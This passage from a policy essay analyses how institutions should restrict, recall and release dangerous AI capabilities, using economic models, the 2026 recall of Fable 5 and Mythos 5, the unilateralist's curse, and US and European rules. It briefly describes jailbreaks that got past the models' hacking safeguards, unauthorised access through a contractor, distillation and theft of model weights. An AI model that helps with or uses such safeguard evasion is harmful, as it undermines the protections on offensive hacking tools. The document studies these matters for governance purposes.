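2. **The burden of proof.** Evidence is often inconclusive, and then whoever had to prove their case loses.
3. **The review date.** Someone has to look again even if nothing has happened.
4. **The default.** This is what happens if the date passes and nobody has acted.
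5. **The trigger for moving back.** It should be an event that somebody will notice, and the rule should name a person who can act on it the same day.

The burden of proof can shift from one side to the other. In an emergency, it makes sense to restrict a capability on thin evidence, as American health officials did when they suspended the RotaShield vaccine after 15 reports. But within weeks, the people who imposed the restriction should have to justify keeping it on better evidence than they started with, so that the emergency standard doesn't become permanent.

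### Expiry and its default

When a time limit expires, some rules release a capability and others restrict it. Google's Project Zero publishes a software flaw when its deadline passes, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. European consent to sell a genetically modified organism lasts at most ten years, and a seller who does not renew it has to stop selling it.

Releasing a capability automatically when the deadline passes risks letting out something dangerous because the reviewers were busy or could not agree. Automatic restriction risks holding back something harmless because nobody got round to reviewing it. The default also determines who has to make a case before the deadline. With automatic release, that burden falls on the people who fear the capability, and with automatic restriction it falls on those who want to use it, who may not know that it exists.

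In the earlier invented example, releasing a capability immediately had an expected loss of 20 units, and refusing to release it had an expected loss of 9.8. Suppose the loss from refusing recurs every year. If the reviewers miss their date, restriction is the default with the smaller expected loss only if somebody notices the lapse within about two years.

A default can also fail in practice. American secrecy orders on patents expire after a year in peacetime unless renewed, but agencies renew almost all of them. Requiring fresh evidence for each renewal would help. A default that moves the capability by only one stage, such as from an embargo to a limited deployment, would also help, because a missed meeting would then do less damage whether the default loosens or tightens restrictions.

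### One threshold for approval and another for withdrawal

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) works out how sure a decision-maker should be that a product is good before releasing it, and how much doubt should lead to its withdrawal. In the model, the product is either good or harmful, and nobody knows which. The decision-maker assigns a probability *q* to the product being good and revises *q* as evidence arrives. The evidence is a noisy signal with variance *ρ*² that drifts upwards at rate *μ* if the product is good and downwards at the same rate if it is harmful.

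Before release, the decision-maker pays for testing. After release, it learns from ordinary use, which costs nothing extra but does real harm if the product is bad. The best policy for society has three thresholds:

- abandon the product if *q* falls to *s*\* during testing;
- approve it if *q* rises to *S*\*;
- withdraw it if *q* later falls to *z*\*.

Henry and colleagues prove that *s*\* ≤ *z*\* ≤ *S*\*, so approval never takes less confidence than staying on the market does.

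The standard for approving a product is higher than the standard for keeping it in use because doubts can be resolved with less harm before release. Another month of testing costs money and delays the benefits, but it doesn't hurt customers. Once the product is in use, withdrawing it would end both the benefits and the chance to learn from its use, so it is worth tolerating a period of poor results in case the product turns out to be good.

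Suppose that a good product yields 1 unit of benefit a year and a harmful one does 9 units of damage. Suppose also that evidence arrives equally fast before and after release, at a speed for which (2*μ*/*ρ*)² equals the discount rate. With these invented inputs, the model gives the following thresholds.

| Yearly cost of testing | Abandon at | Withdraw at | Approve at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30% | 82% | 93% |
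| 0.1 | 67% | 82% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 79% | 82% | 89% |

The gap between the approval and withdrawal thresholds is widest when testing is cheap. When testing is expensive, the decision-maker abandons doubtful products and approves promising ones sooner, leaving more to be learned after release. The withdrawal threshold does not depend on the cost of testing, because testing is over by then. It is below 90%, the point at which expected benefit and harm are equal, because later evidence may be favorable.

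The gap also determines how bad an incident has to be before a product is withdrawn. Suppose a product is approved at 92%, or odds of about 11.5 to 1 that it is good. An incident twice as likely with a harmful product as with a good one halves the odds, which lowers *q* to about 85%, and the product is kept. The product is withdrawn if the incident is three times as likely, because *q* then falls to about 79%.

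The model assumes that withdrawal causes no losses, ends all access and is permanent. Real institutions often want to restore a withdrawn capability, but the model has no rule for when to do so. Restoring access as soon as *q* climbed back to 82% would be odd, because the next piece of bad news would end it again and each interruption would hurt users. Requiring something close to the original approval standard seems more sensible.

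### What liability changes

A company left alone in this model would launch at once and never withdraw, because it earns the same whether or not the product harms other people. Charging it for the damage (liability) gives it a reason to test and to stop. If the company also collects all the benefits of a good product, charging it for all the damage leads it to make exactly the right decisions.

Charging for the whole damage works less well when much of the benefit goes to other people, as with a vaccine. If the company earns only half a unit a year from a product worth 1 unit to society, and has to pay for all 9 units of damage, it will withdraw at 90% instead of 82% and abandon testing too soon. A smaller charge, which leaves it 4.5 units a year worse off when the product is harmful, restores society's ratio of 1 to 9 and makes it withdraw at the right point. But the company now has only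 half as much at stake as society, so more information is worth less to it. It is too quick both to give up on doubtful products and to launch promising ones.

A regulator that controls both approval and withdrawal can instead use liability to discourage excessive testing. Without liability, a company that keeps most of the benefits and bears none of the harm will go on testing a poor product for too long, hoping for a lucky run of results that gets it approved. Where outsiders get most of the benefit, the company may test too little, and Henry and colleagues find that the regulator should then drop liability altogether and set more lenient thresholds for both approval and withdrawal.

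I would be cautious about applying that last result to capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. In the main model, harm builds up gradually while the product is in use, so there is time to notice and stop. The economists point out that if harm instead arrives as a single accident with a fixed penalty, liability would not make the company withdraw the product afterwards, because the damage is already done, and a regulator would have to order the withdrawal.

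### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version without the hacking safeguards, to vetted defenders. Three days later, the US government forced it to withdraw both.

The public had a fair amount of evidence at launch, nearly all of it from the developer. Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of dangerous tasks. It also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. The government had also tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to a person close to the company cited in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

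On June 12, at 5:21 pm in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the requirement applied "until further notice". Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and it switched both models off for everyone.

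The government published no evidence. The letter mentioned the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models but, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes, did not explain which military uses they made possible. The letter became public only when Bloomberg printed it on June 16.

Outsiders had two conflicting accounts, which Rozenshtein (2026) sets side by side in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a narrow jailbreak that had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws, and complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity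 executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to be lifted.

The models came back in two steps. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. In his letter he cited "significant progress" in talks and "appropriate safeguards" but did not mention Fable 5. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and on July 1 Fable 5 returned worldwide. Mythos 5 was available again to the approved American organisations, but many of the other partners were still waiting.

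Much more evidence came out when Fable 5 returned. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model that Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

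If that is right, the marginal risk was small and the recall was a mistake. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the government has offered no evidence against it. Officials may also have had another motive. Semafor reports that they worried about Mythos partners with links to China, a concern that fixing the jailbreak would not address.

#### What the interruption cost

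The public lost access to Fable 5 for nearly 19 days, and the approved American defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for about two weeks. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most people could fall back on a weaker one. Subscribers had been due 14 days of Fable 5 at no extra cost but got between three and four. When Fable 5 returned, they could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until July 7.

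Defenders had more to lose. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the withdrawal stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies, and Semafor found European officials frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Nobody seems to have estimated the losses in money or counted the flaws that went unfixed. Some of the loss was also permanent, because the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. CyberScoop expects this to make Fable 5 harder to use for defence.

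#### How the order compares with a transition rule

The June 12 order had almost none of the parts of a transition rule. It set no standard of evidence and no review date, the restriction continued by default, and Anthropic had to prove that the models should return. Users had no obvious way to appeal. A company called Legion Legaltech went to court on June 23, disputing, among other things, whether sending a prompt to a model on someone else's computer counts as an export.

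The letter of June 30 was somewhat better. Techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. The department has a real trigger for bringing back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments, but it can also do so "should circumstances change", which could cover almost any change.

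Anthropic could also have published a rule in advance for how serious a jailbreak would have to be to justify a recall. At launch it said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, so a jailbreak was the most likely reason for a recall. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others could find the technique. The scores would be a reasonable basis for a recall rule if someone other than the developer assigned them.

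### Why irreversible promotion needs stronger evidence

Whatever its merits, the recall worked. Anthropic was able to cut off its users within hours because, as Rozenshtein explains, the weights of a hosted model never leave the company's servers.

The same order would have had very little effect on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, or on a published method, since a retraction might only draw attention to it. For these forms of release, demotion mostly means withholding the next version.

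The approval model shows how losing the option of withdrawal should affect the standard of proof. In the middle row of the table, the decision-maker approves at 92% with that option and at 94% without it. The tolerable chance that the product is harmful therefore falls from about 8% to 6%, a cut of more than a quarter, although the product is no more dangerous.

The calculation probably understates the difference for AI because it holds the yearly damage fixed. People who download a model can also strip out its safeguards, so a harmful release that is already permanent does more damage each year.

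Many releases are neither easy nor impossible to recall. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities that a regulator can undo only at a cost, and find that the regulator should sometimes commit in advance not to reopen its decision. This supports resolving more uncertainty before approval. It also means that an institution should treat a hosted general release and the publication of weights as separate promotions, because approval for the first is not enough evidence to approve the second.

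### A worked register

In this invented case, a company has built an AI tool that finds flaws in the controllers that run pumps at waterworks. The company's review board keeps a register of every decision.

| Date | Decision | Evidence | Next review, and the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2027 | Sandbox | The tool finds 31 flaws in copies of 12 controllers and writes working attacks for four | April 12; the tool stays in the sandbox |
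| April 12 | Limited deployment: 40 waterworks scan their own pumps through a hosted service that will not write attacks | Five testers, with two weeks each, fail to make the service write one | July 11; access ends |
| June 3 | Embargo: the board suspends all scanning | An employee at one waterworks uses a flaw from a scan to stop a pump at another | July 3; scanning resumes |
| July 1 | Embargo confirmed until 90% of the affected controllers have a patch | The patch is ready, but only 35% have it | October 1; limited deployment resumes |
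| September 20 | General release of the hosted service, from October 4; the weights stay private | 93% have the patch, and 600 attempts to attack patched controllers with the tool's help all fail | March 20, 2028; the service continues |

The April entry also defined the trigger as any use of the tool's findings against equipment the user did not own. The board could therefore act on June 3 without first debating whether one stopped pump was serious enough. It had evidence from only one incident, so it gave itself 30 days to justify the suspension, and scanning would resume if it failed to do so. By July it knew that thousands of pumps had the same flaw, which supported a longer embargo.

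By the 3/*n* rule, the 600 failures in the September evidence still allow a success rate of up to 0.5%, and real attackers will try more than 600 times. The board accepts this because it can switch the service off. The same evidence would not justify publishing the weights, and the register records this so that no one cites the September decision as a precedent.

One of the 40 waterworks appealed on June 10. It had done nothing wrong, and the suspension had cut it off from reports on six unrepaired flaws in its own pumps. Three people who had taken no part in the June 3 decision heard the appeal. The suspension stayed in force during the appeal because a second attack would have been easy. On June 24 they upheld the ban on scanning but gave every participant the reports on its own equipment. The board had suspended more than it needed to, and a user harmed by the excess was well placed to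 notice it.

People who would bear the risk of a release also need a right of appeal. The waterworks whose pump stopped in June had never joined the trial and might reasonably object to the general release, so the September decision takes effect only after two weeks. This wait isn't strictly necessary for a hosted service, because the board could reverse its decision later, but it would be essential before publishing weights or a paper, because a successful appeal could not undo the publication.

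## Who makes the release decision

The company's own review board made every decision about the waterworks scanner. A regulator would probably have moved more slowly and known less about the tool, but it would have had no product to sell. Most choices about who decides involve a similar trade-off.

### Five possible deciders

| Decider | Knowledge | Incentive | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
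| The discoverer | Knows the capability best, but often not who is exposed to it | Credit, sales or a wish to warn people | Hours | Almost none before release |
| An internal board | Sees the test results and the company's plans | Its members' employer usually gains from release | Days | Answers to the company's leaders |
| An independent committee | Brings outside expertise, but relies on the discoverer for data | Little to gain from release, some fear of blame | Weeks or months | Good if it publishes its reasons, though it often only advises |
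| A national government | Has intelligence about attackers, but may need the developer's help with the technology | Public safety, national advantage, politics | Hours under existing powers, months or years for new rules | Courts and legislators, if they can see the reasons |
| An international body | Pools what many countries know | Considers people abroad, but its members protect their own interests | Months or years | Answers to member governments and can rarely enforce anything |

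The US government's June 12 letter took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within hours because it relied on existing export controls, whereas the government needed more than 14 months to write its new policy on pathogen research.

No single decision-maker has all the relevant knowledge. A developer can measure what its model does to a practice network but can't tell how many hospitals run the same vulnerable software. An intelligence agency may know which foreign groups want such a tool but be unable to share that information. A decision-maker can fill some of these gaps by running its own tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five leading AI developers, so a government could test their models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

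A company earns money from a release, so its board will tend to be too lenient. A committee can be too strict, because its members will face blame if they approve a release that ends in disaster, while few people will notice if they delay a treatment. It therefore makes sense to let whoever can act fastest impose a temporary restriction, but to require agreement from someone with less to gain before an irreversible release.

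### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions are not enough when several people can each make the decision alone. Suppose that five laboratories discover the same dangerous capability, and that each would release it only if it sincerely believed this was safe. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and they judge independently. The chance that at least one releases it is:

1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 ≈ 41%

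With 20 laboratories, the chance would be 88%. With five laboratories, each would have to cut its error rate to about 2% to bring the chance down to 10%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013; final version 2016) gave the problem its name. In its basic model, each agent estimates the value of an action with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. One agent is enough, so the outcome for everyone depends on the most optimistic estimate. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. *Unilateralist's curse* (Effective Altruism Concepts) gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as a real example.

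Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas propose a "principle of conformity", which asks agents in this position to be less willing to act alone. They describe three ways to follow it:

- The agents share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts.
- Each agent corrects for the curse privately, by asking what it would mean if nobody else had acted.
- Each agent defers to the group or to an authority, even if it still disagrees.

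The second remedy can reverse a decision. Suppose a capability is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each laboratory judges it correctly 90% of the time. A laboratory that judges it safe should be 90% confident. If it then learns that the other four judged it dangerous, its confidence should fall to about 0.1%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues on similar grounds that the curse mostly affects agents who ignore their own fallibility.

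A laboratory rarely knows why its rivals have held back. They may have judged the capability dangerous, or they may not have found it yet. Sharing evidence would settle this, but competitors have reasons not to share. At least one AI developer, Connor Leahy, deferred to others and dropped his plan to publish a copy of GPT-2. Two students at Brown released their own copy anyway, which was enough to make the capability public.

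The 41% also depends on the laboratories making independent mistakes. If all five rely on the same faulty test, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance of a wrongful release is only 10%. But then consulting one another won't help, because they will all have made the same mistake.

### How the same logic suppresses safe releases

If any of the five laboratories can block a release, the most pessimistic one decides. With the same error rate, a safe capability has a 41% chance of being withheld. The laboratories could vote instead, and the number of votes required would determine whether they more often release dangerous capabilities or withhold safe ones.

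| Votes needed to release | Chance of releasing a dangerous capability | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

When five people vote on a release, a simple majority does well at avoiding both wrongful releases and wrongful refusals. If a wrongful release would be far worse than a wrongful refusal, requiring four votes may be better. Requiring all five makes sense only if the harm would be enormous, because going from four votes to five prevents very few additional wrongful releases and blocks many more safe ones.

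American secrecy orders on patents let any one worried agency veto publication. Vetoes can also accumulate without anyone planning it. The bird flu papers of 2012 had to get past a US biosecurity board, two journals and, in one case, the Dutch export authorities.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to how people use the idea, which is often to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, because dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress. An employee who warns the public about a dangerous product also acts unilaterally, and asking them to defer to colleagues would protect the company rather than the public. Deference is easier to justify when the release is irreversible and the others have examined the evidence and have no stake in the answer.

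### The June 2026 executive order

The United States could escape the curse by having one authority decide for all its developers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, goes part of the way. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process has these steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for the hacking abilities of AI models.
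2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court.

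The order sets no date for public release, although many news reports described the 30 days as a review before it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order never defines "trusted partner" or limits how long the partners' early access may last. In principle, a model could stay with the government and a few favoured companies indefinitely.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other weaknesses. Developers can decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. If the government collects sensitive details about the models, its own systems also become a target for thieves.

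Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open-weight models. Voluntary review was never likely to reach Chinese developers. But because open-weight models can't be recalled once released, excluding them means that the government reviews only the releases a developer could still recall.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and "de facto licensing"

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26 to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this at the government's request and did not name the customers. The company said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold. OpenAI accepted the limit on customers as a temporary step but did not want government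 control over access to become the "long-term default".

Earlier that month, an OpenAI executive told Politico that no single laboratory should make such decisions alone and that the company wanted mandatory evaluations. Wanting a rule that applies to everyone is consistent with objecting to a request that isn't based on a published standard.

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. Conner had made the same argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. The order disclaimed licensing, but ten days later the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI dropped its planned open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved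 a broad launch by the company. Conner concludes that a request is hardly voluntary when the government has just shown what it can do to a company.

The liberal Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation agree on this. In June, the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the order an involuntary licensing regime.

The licensing label fits the few companies that negotiate directly with Washington better than it fits the whole industry. A licensing requirement normally makes it illegal to go ahead without permission, but the order sets no penalty. OpenAI also cited its own uncertainty about Sol as a reason for a phased release, so the government's request may not have been the only cause. Still, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", so the company probably would not have chosen the same limits on its own.

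The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Officials had also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to stop publishing its model assessments, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

### Reports of secret rejections

On December 6, VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models".

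The report doesn't name the models or explain why they were rejected. It attributes the rejections to the administration, not specifically to the NSA, and the "several" models may include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose withdrawal was public. Barrett reported that the NSA later denied it was slowing AI, but that denial was a response to the separate reports about cryptography research. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government has stopped a model they have never heard of.

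VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models by attacking them. If so, it is hard to leave out. But it has an unusual conflict of interest, because it both protects American computers and breaks into foreign ones. Early access to a model that finds software flaws would help with both jobs, and a longer review would extend the agency's advantage. The agency kept a code-breaking method secret for such reasons in the 1970s. There is no public evidence that it has delayed an AI model for this purpose, but the possibility is a good reason for someone else to check its decisions.

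### Legal duties in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all put legal duties on developers of the most capable models, but they differ in what happens when an authority thinks a release is too dangerous.

| Law | Main duties | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it, report serious incidents | The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
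| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents | None in advance; the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | None in advance; the state can seek fines |

Of the three, only the EU's law lets an authority stop a release, and even that law doesn't require developers to get approval before launch. The Commission must first evaluate the model or find a breach, so it is more likely to recall a model than to block its release. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

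California's law constrains release decisions indirectly. A large developer that publishes a promise not to release models above a certain level of risk can be fined for breaking it. But the developer writes the promise, and a million-dollar fine is small for such a company. New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have forbidden releases posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The amended law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

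CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American and foreign laws are converging on written safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessment. Disclosure can influence a release because customers, journalists and courts can use what a company has published, and it also lets regulators learn from failures. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, and cites doubts that American state laws are suited to such events.

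The lawmakers behind these rules seem to recognise their limits. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators who led the drafting of three state laws urged AI companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe. They asked for voluntary restraint because their laws could not order it. The US laws written for the most capable models cannot stop a release, and the review that delayed GPT-5.6 Sol has no dedicated law authorising it.

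### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Congress fill this gap. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the government could block training as well as releases. A developer would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

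That waiting period applies to a developer's decision to use a new model to work on its successor. Most release rules do not cover this decision, although such work is one of the model's most consequential uses, even if no customer has access.

Anthropic CEO Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait of its own. The company has also delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks.

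Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a wait of 14 days per model generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that models would reach a dangerous level of capability only six generations after rapid self-improvement begins. Anthropic's waits would then add 84 days in total, while the waits proposed for the law would add 12 to 18 months. Even the longer delay would help only if people used it to solve the safety problems.

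David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, attacked the plan from the other side. He called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. In his view, large developers can afford the fixed cost of audits and evaluators, but the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

The strength of this charge depends on whom the law would cover. According to Quartz (2026), an earlier Anthropic proposal, from June, would have applied only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. A start-up adapting a model for hospitals would have been exempt. If Congress kept those thresholds, the direct cost to small firms would be low.

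Some safety advocates would object to the exemption because small models that anyone can download and modify may have few safeguards. Lowering the thresholds to cover these models would make Sacks's complaint much stronger. Testing models for dangerous abilities, whatever the size of their developer, might be a better way to decide which developers to cover, but someone would have to pay for the tests.

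Large companies could also capture a regulator under the present arrangement, without any statute. Just Security argues that they may gain more from informal access to the White House than from comprehensive legislation, because they can help choose the trusted partners. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* quotes a scholar who broadly supports the June order but warns that it could become a gatekeeping system that favours established firms. A public statute would at least make capture easier to see.

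Anthropic's competitors have supported stronger oversight in general terms, but not necessarily this plan. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. The proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed would require government evaluation but not let the evaluator block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. By early December, Congress had passed no new law in response to his first appeal in September.

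### Accountability when the reasons are secret

Some reasons for restricting a capability have to stay secret because explaining them would help attackers, but the decision can still be open to challenge. De Mooy points out that the government has long published technical limits in its export rules, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A developer could tell in advance whether the rules applied without learning what the government could break.

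For AI models, De Mooy wants public criteria for which models need review and who gets early access. Reviews would have a maximum length. The developer would receive written reasons for the decision, with only narrow redactions, and could appeal to a different government authority. The public would learn every year how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews had taken and what it had decided, and none of these measures would require anyone to publish an exploit.

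When the time limit expires, De Mooy would allow the release unless the government used a specific legal power to stop it. This is reasonable for a hosted model, because the developer could withdraw it later. For open weights, a missed deadline could cause permanent harm, so a better default would be to allow only hosted access.

An appeal needs to be heard by someone who has the security clearance to see the evidence, works outside the agency that made the decision, and has the power to reverse it. American judges already examine classified evidence in private in some cases. Conner wants court review and mandatory disclosure for any government restriction on a model, and possibly a power for Congress to override the restriction.

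Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in a 1965 film censorship case. A censor had to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove that the restriction was justified. If the same rules applied to AI, the government rather than the developer would have to go to court and prove its case.

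An agency should also write down its reasons when it makes the decision, so that it can't invent better ones after a challenge. It could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the document that day and release the document itself once the danger has passed. Companies that withhold capabilities could do the same. Until the release, the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies could check those reasons, but only if the company can't remove the evaluators for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

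## How soon others reach a restricted capability

A restriction stops being effective once people outside it have the same capability. Its benefit depends on the defences people build before then, so an institution needs to measure both its lead time and that protective work. Nearly all published figures concern lead time, which is easier to estimate.

### Five ways a lead can end

Rivals may develop the capability independently. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen. By June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was beating Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. A restriction can remain effective only while every developer that catches up also restricts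 its model.

A rival can also train another model to imitate a model's answers, a method known as distillation. In March 2023 a team at Stanford University spent less than $600 to train a small model, Alpaca, on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Later research found that models trained this way pick up the original's style more easily than its skill, so distillation probably saves a rival only some of the work. Distillation also requires access to the original model's answers, which a developer can limit by vetting users.

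Recipients may leak what they receive. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted the files on a public forum. Meta could not take them back. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor in April 2026 was using a hosted service, so Anthropic could still revoke its access.

A thief who copies an AI model's weights gets the whole capability at once. Theft may also leave no public sign, so the owner can keep believing it has a lead. In a 2024 report, RAND listed 38 ways to attack the security of model weights, including bribing staff.

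Once a capability is available, falling costs let more people use it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the cost of running two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28.

### The British study of open-weight models

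The release of an open-weight model puts a capability into uncontrolled hands on a known date, which makes lead time unusually easy to measure. AISI published its first public measurement in July 2026. It gave open and closed models the same tests, found the closed model that each open one matched, and compared their release dates:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the closed model it matches

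One set of tests had 70 narrow tasks, each needing a particular skill such as reverse engineering or breaking into a website. The easiest suited someone with a technical background and little knowledge of security, and the hardest needed a specialist with ten years' experience. Models got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as two leading American models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model from five months earlier.

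AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not among the leading models for hacking even when it was new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It is also unclear whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or is just bad at long tasks.

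The lag has shortened from the six to ten months that AISI measured in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI thinks its method slightly underestimates the open models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The lag can be calculated only for levels that open-weight models have already reached, so the July figures would have been the same even if those models had been about to stall below Mythos Preview's level for two years.

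The lag between releases also excludes the time a closed model spends inside the company before launch. Developers now keep some of their strongest models internal, so lead time measured from the discovery of a capability may be much longer than the release lag.

The lag also depends on the subject. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, found that the model matched an American model from February in hacking but one from December in overall ability. An estimate for hacking is therefore a poor guide to how soon others will catch up in chemistry or biology.

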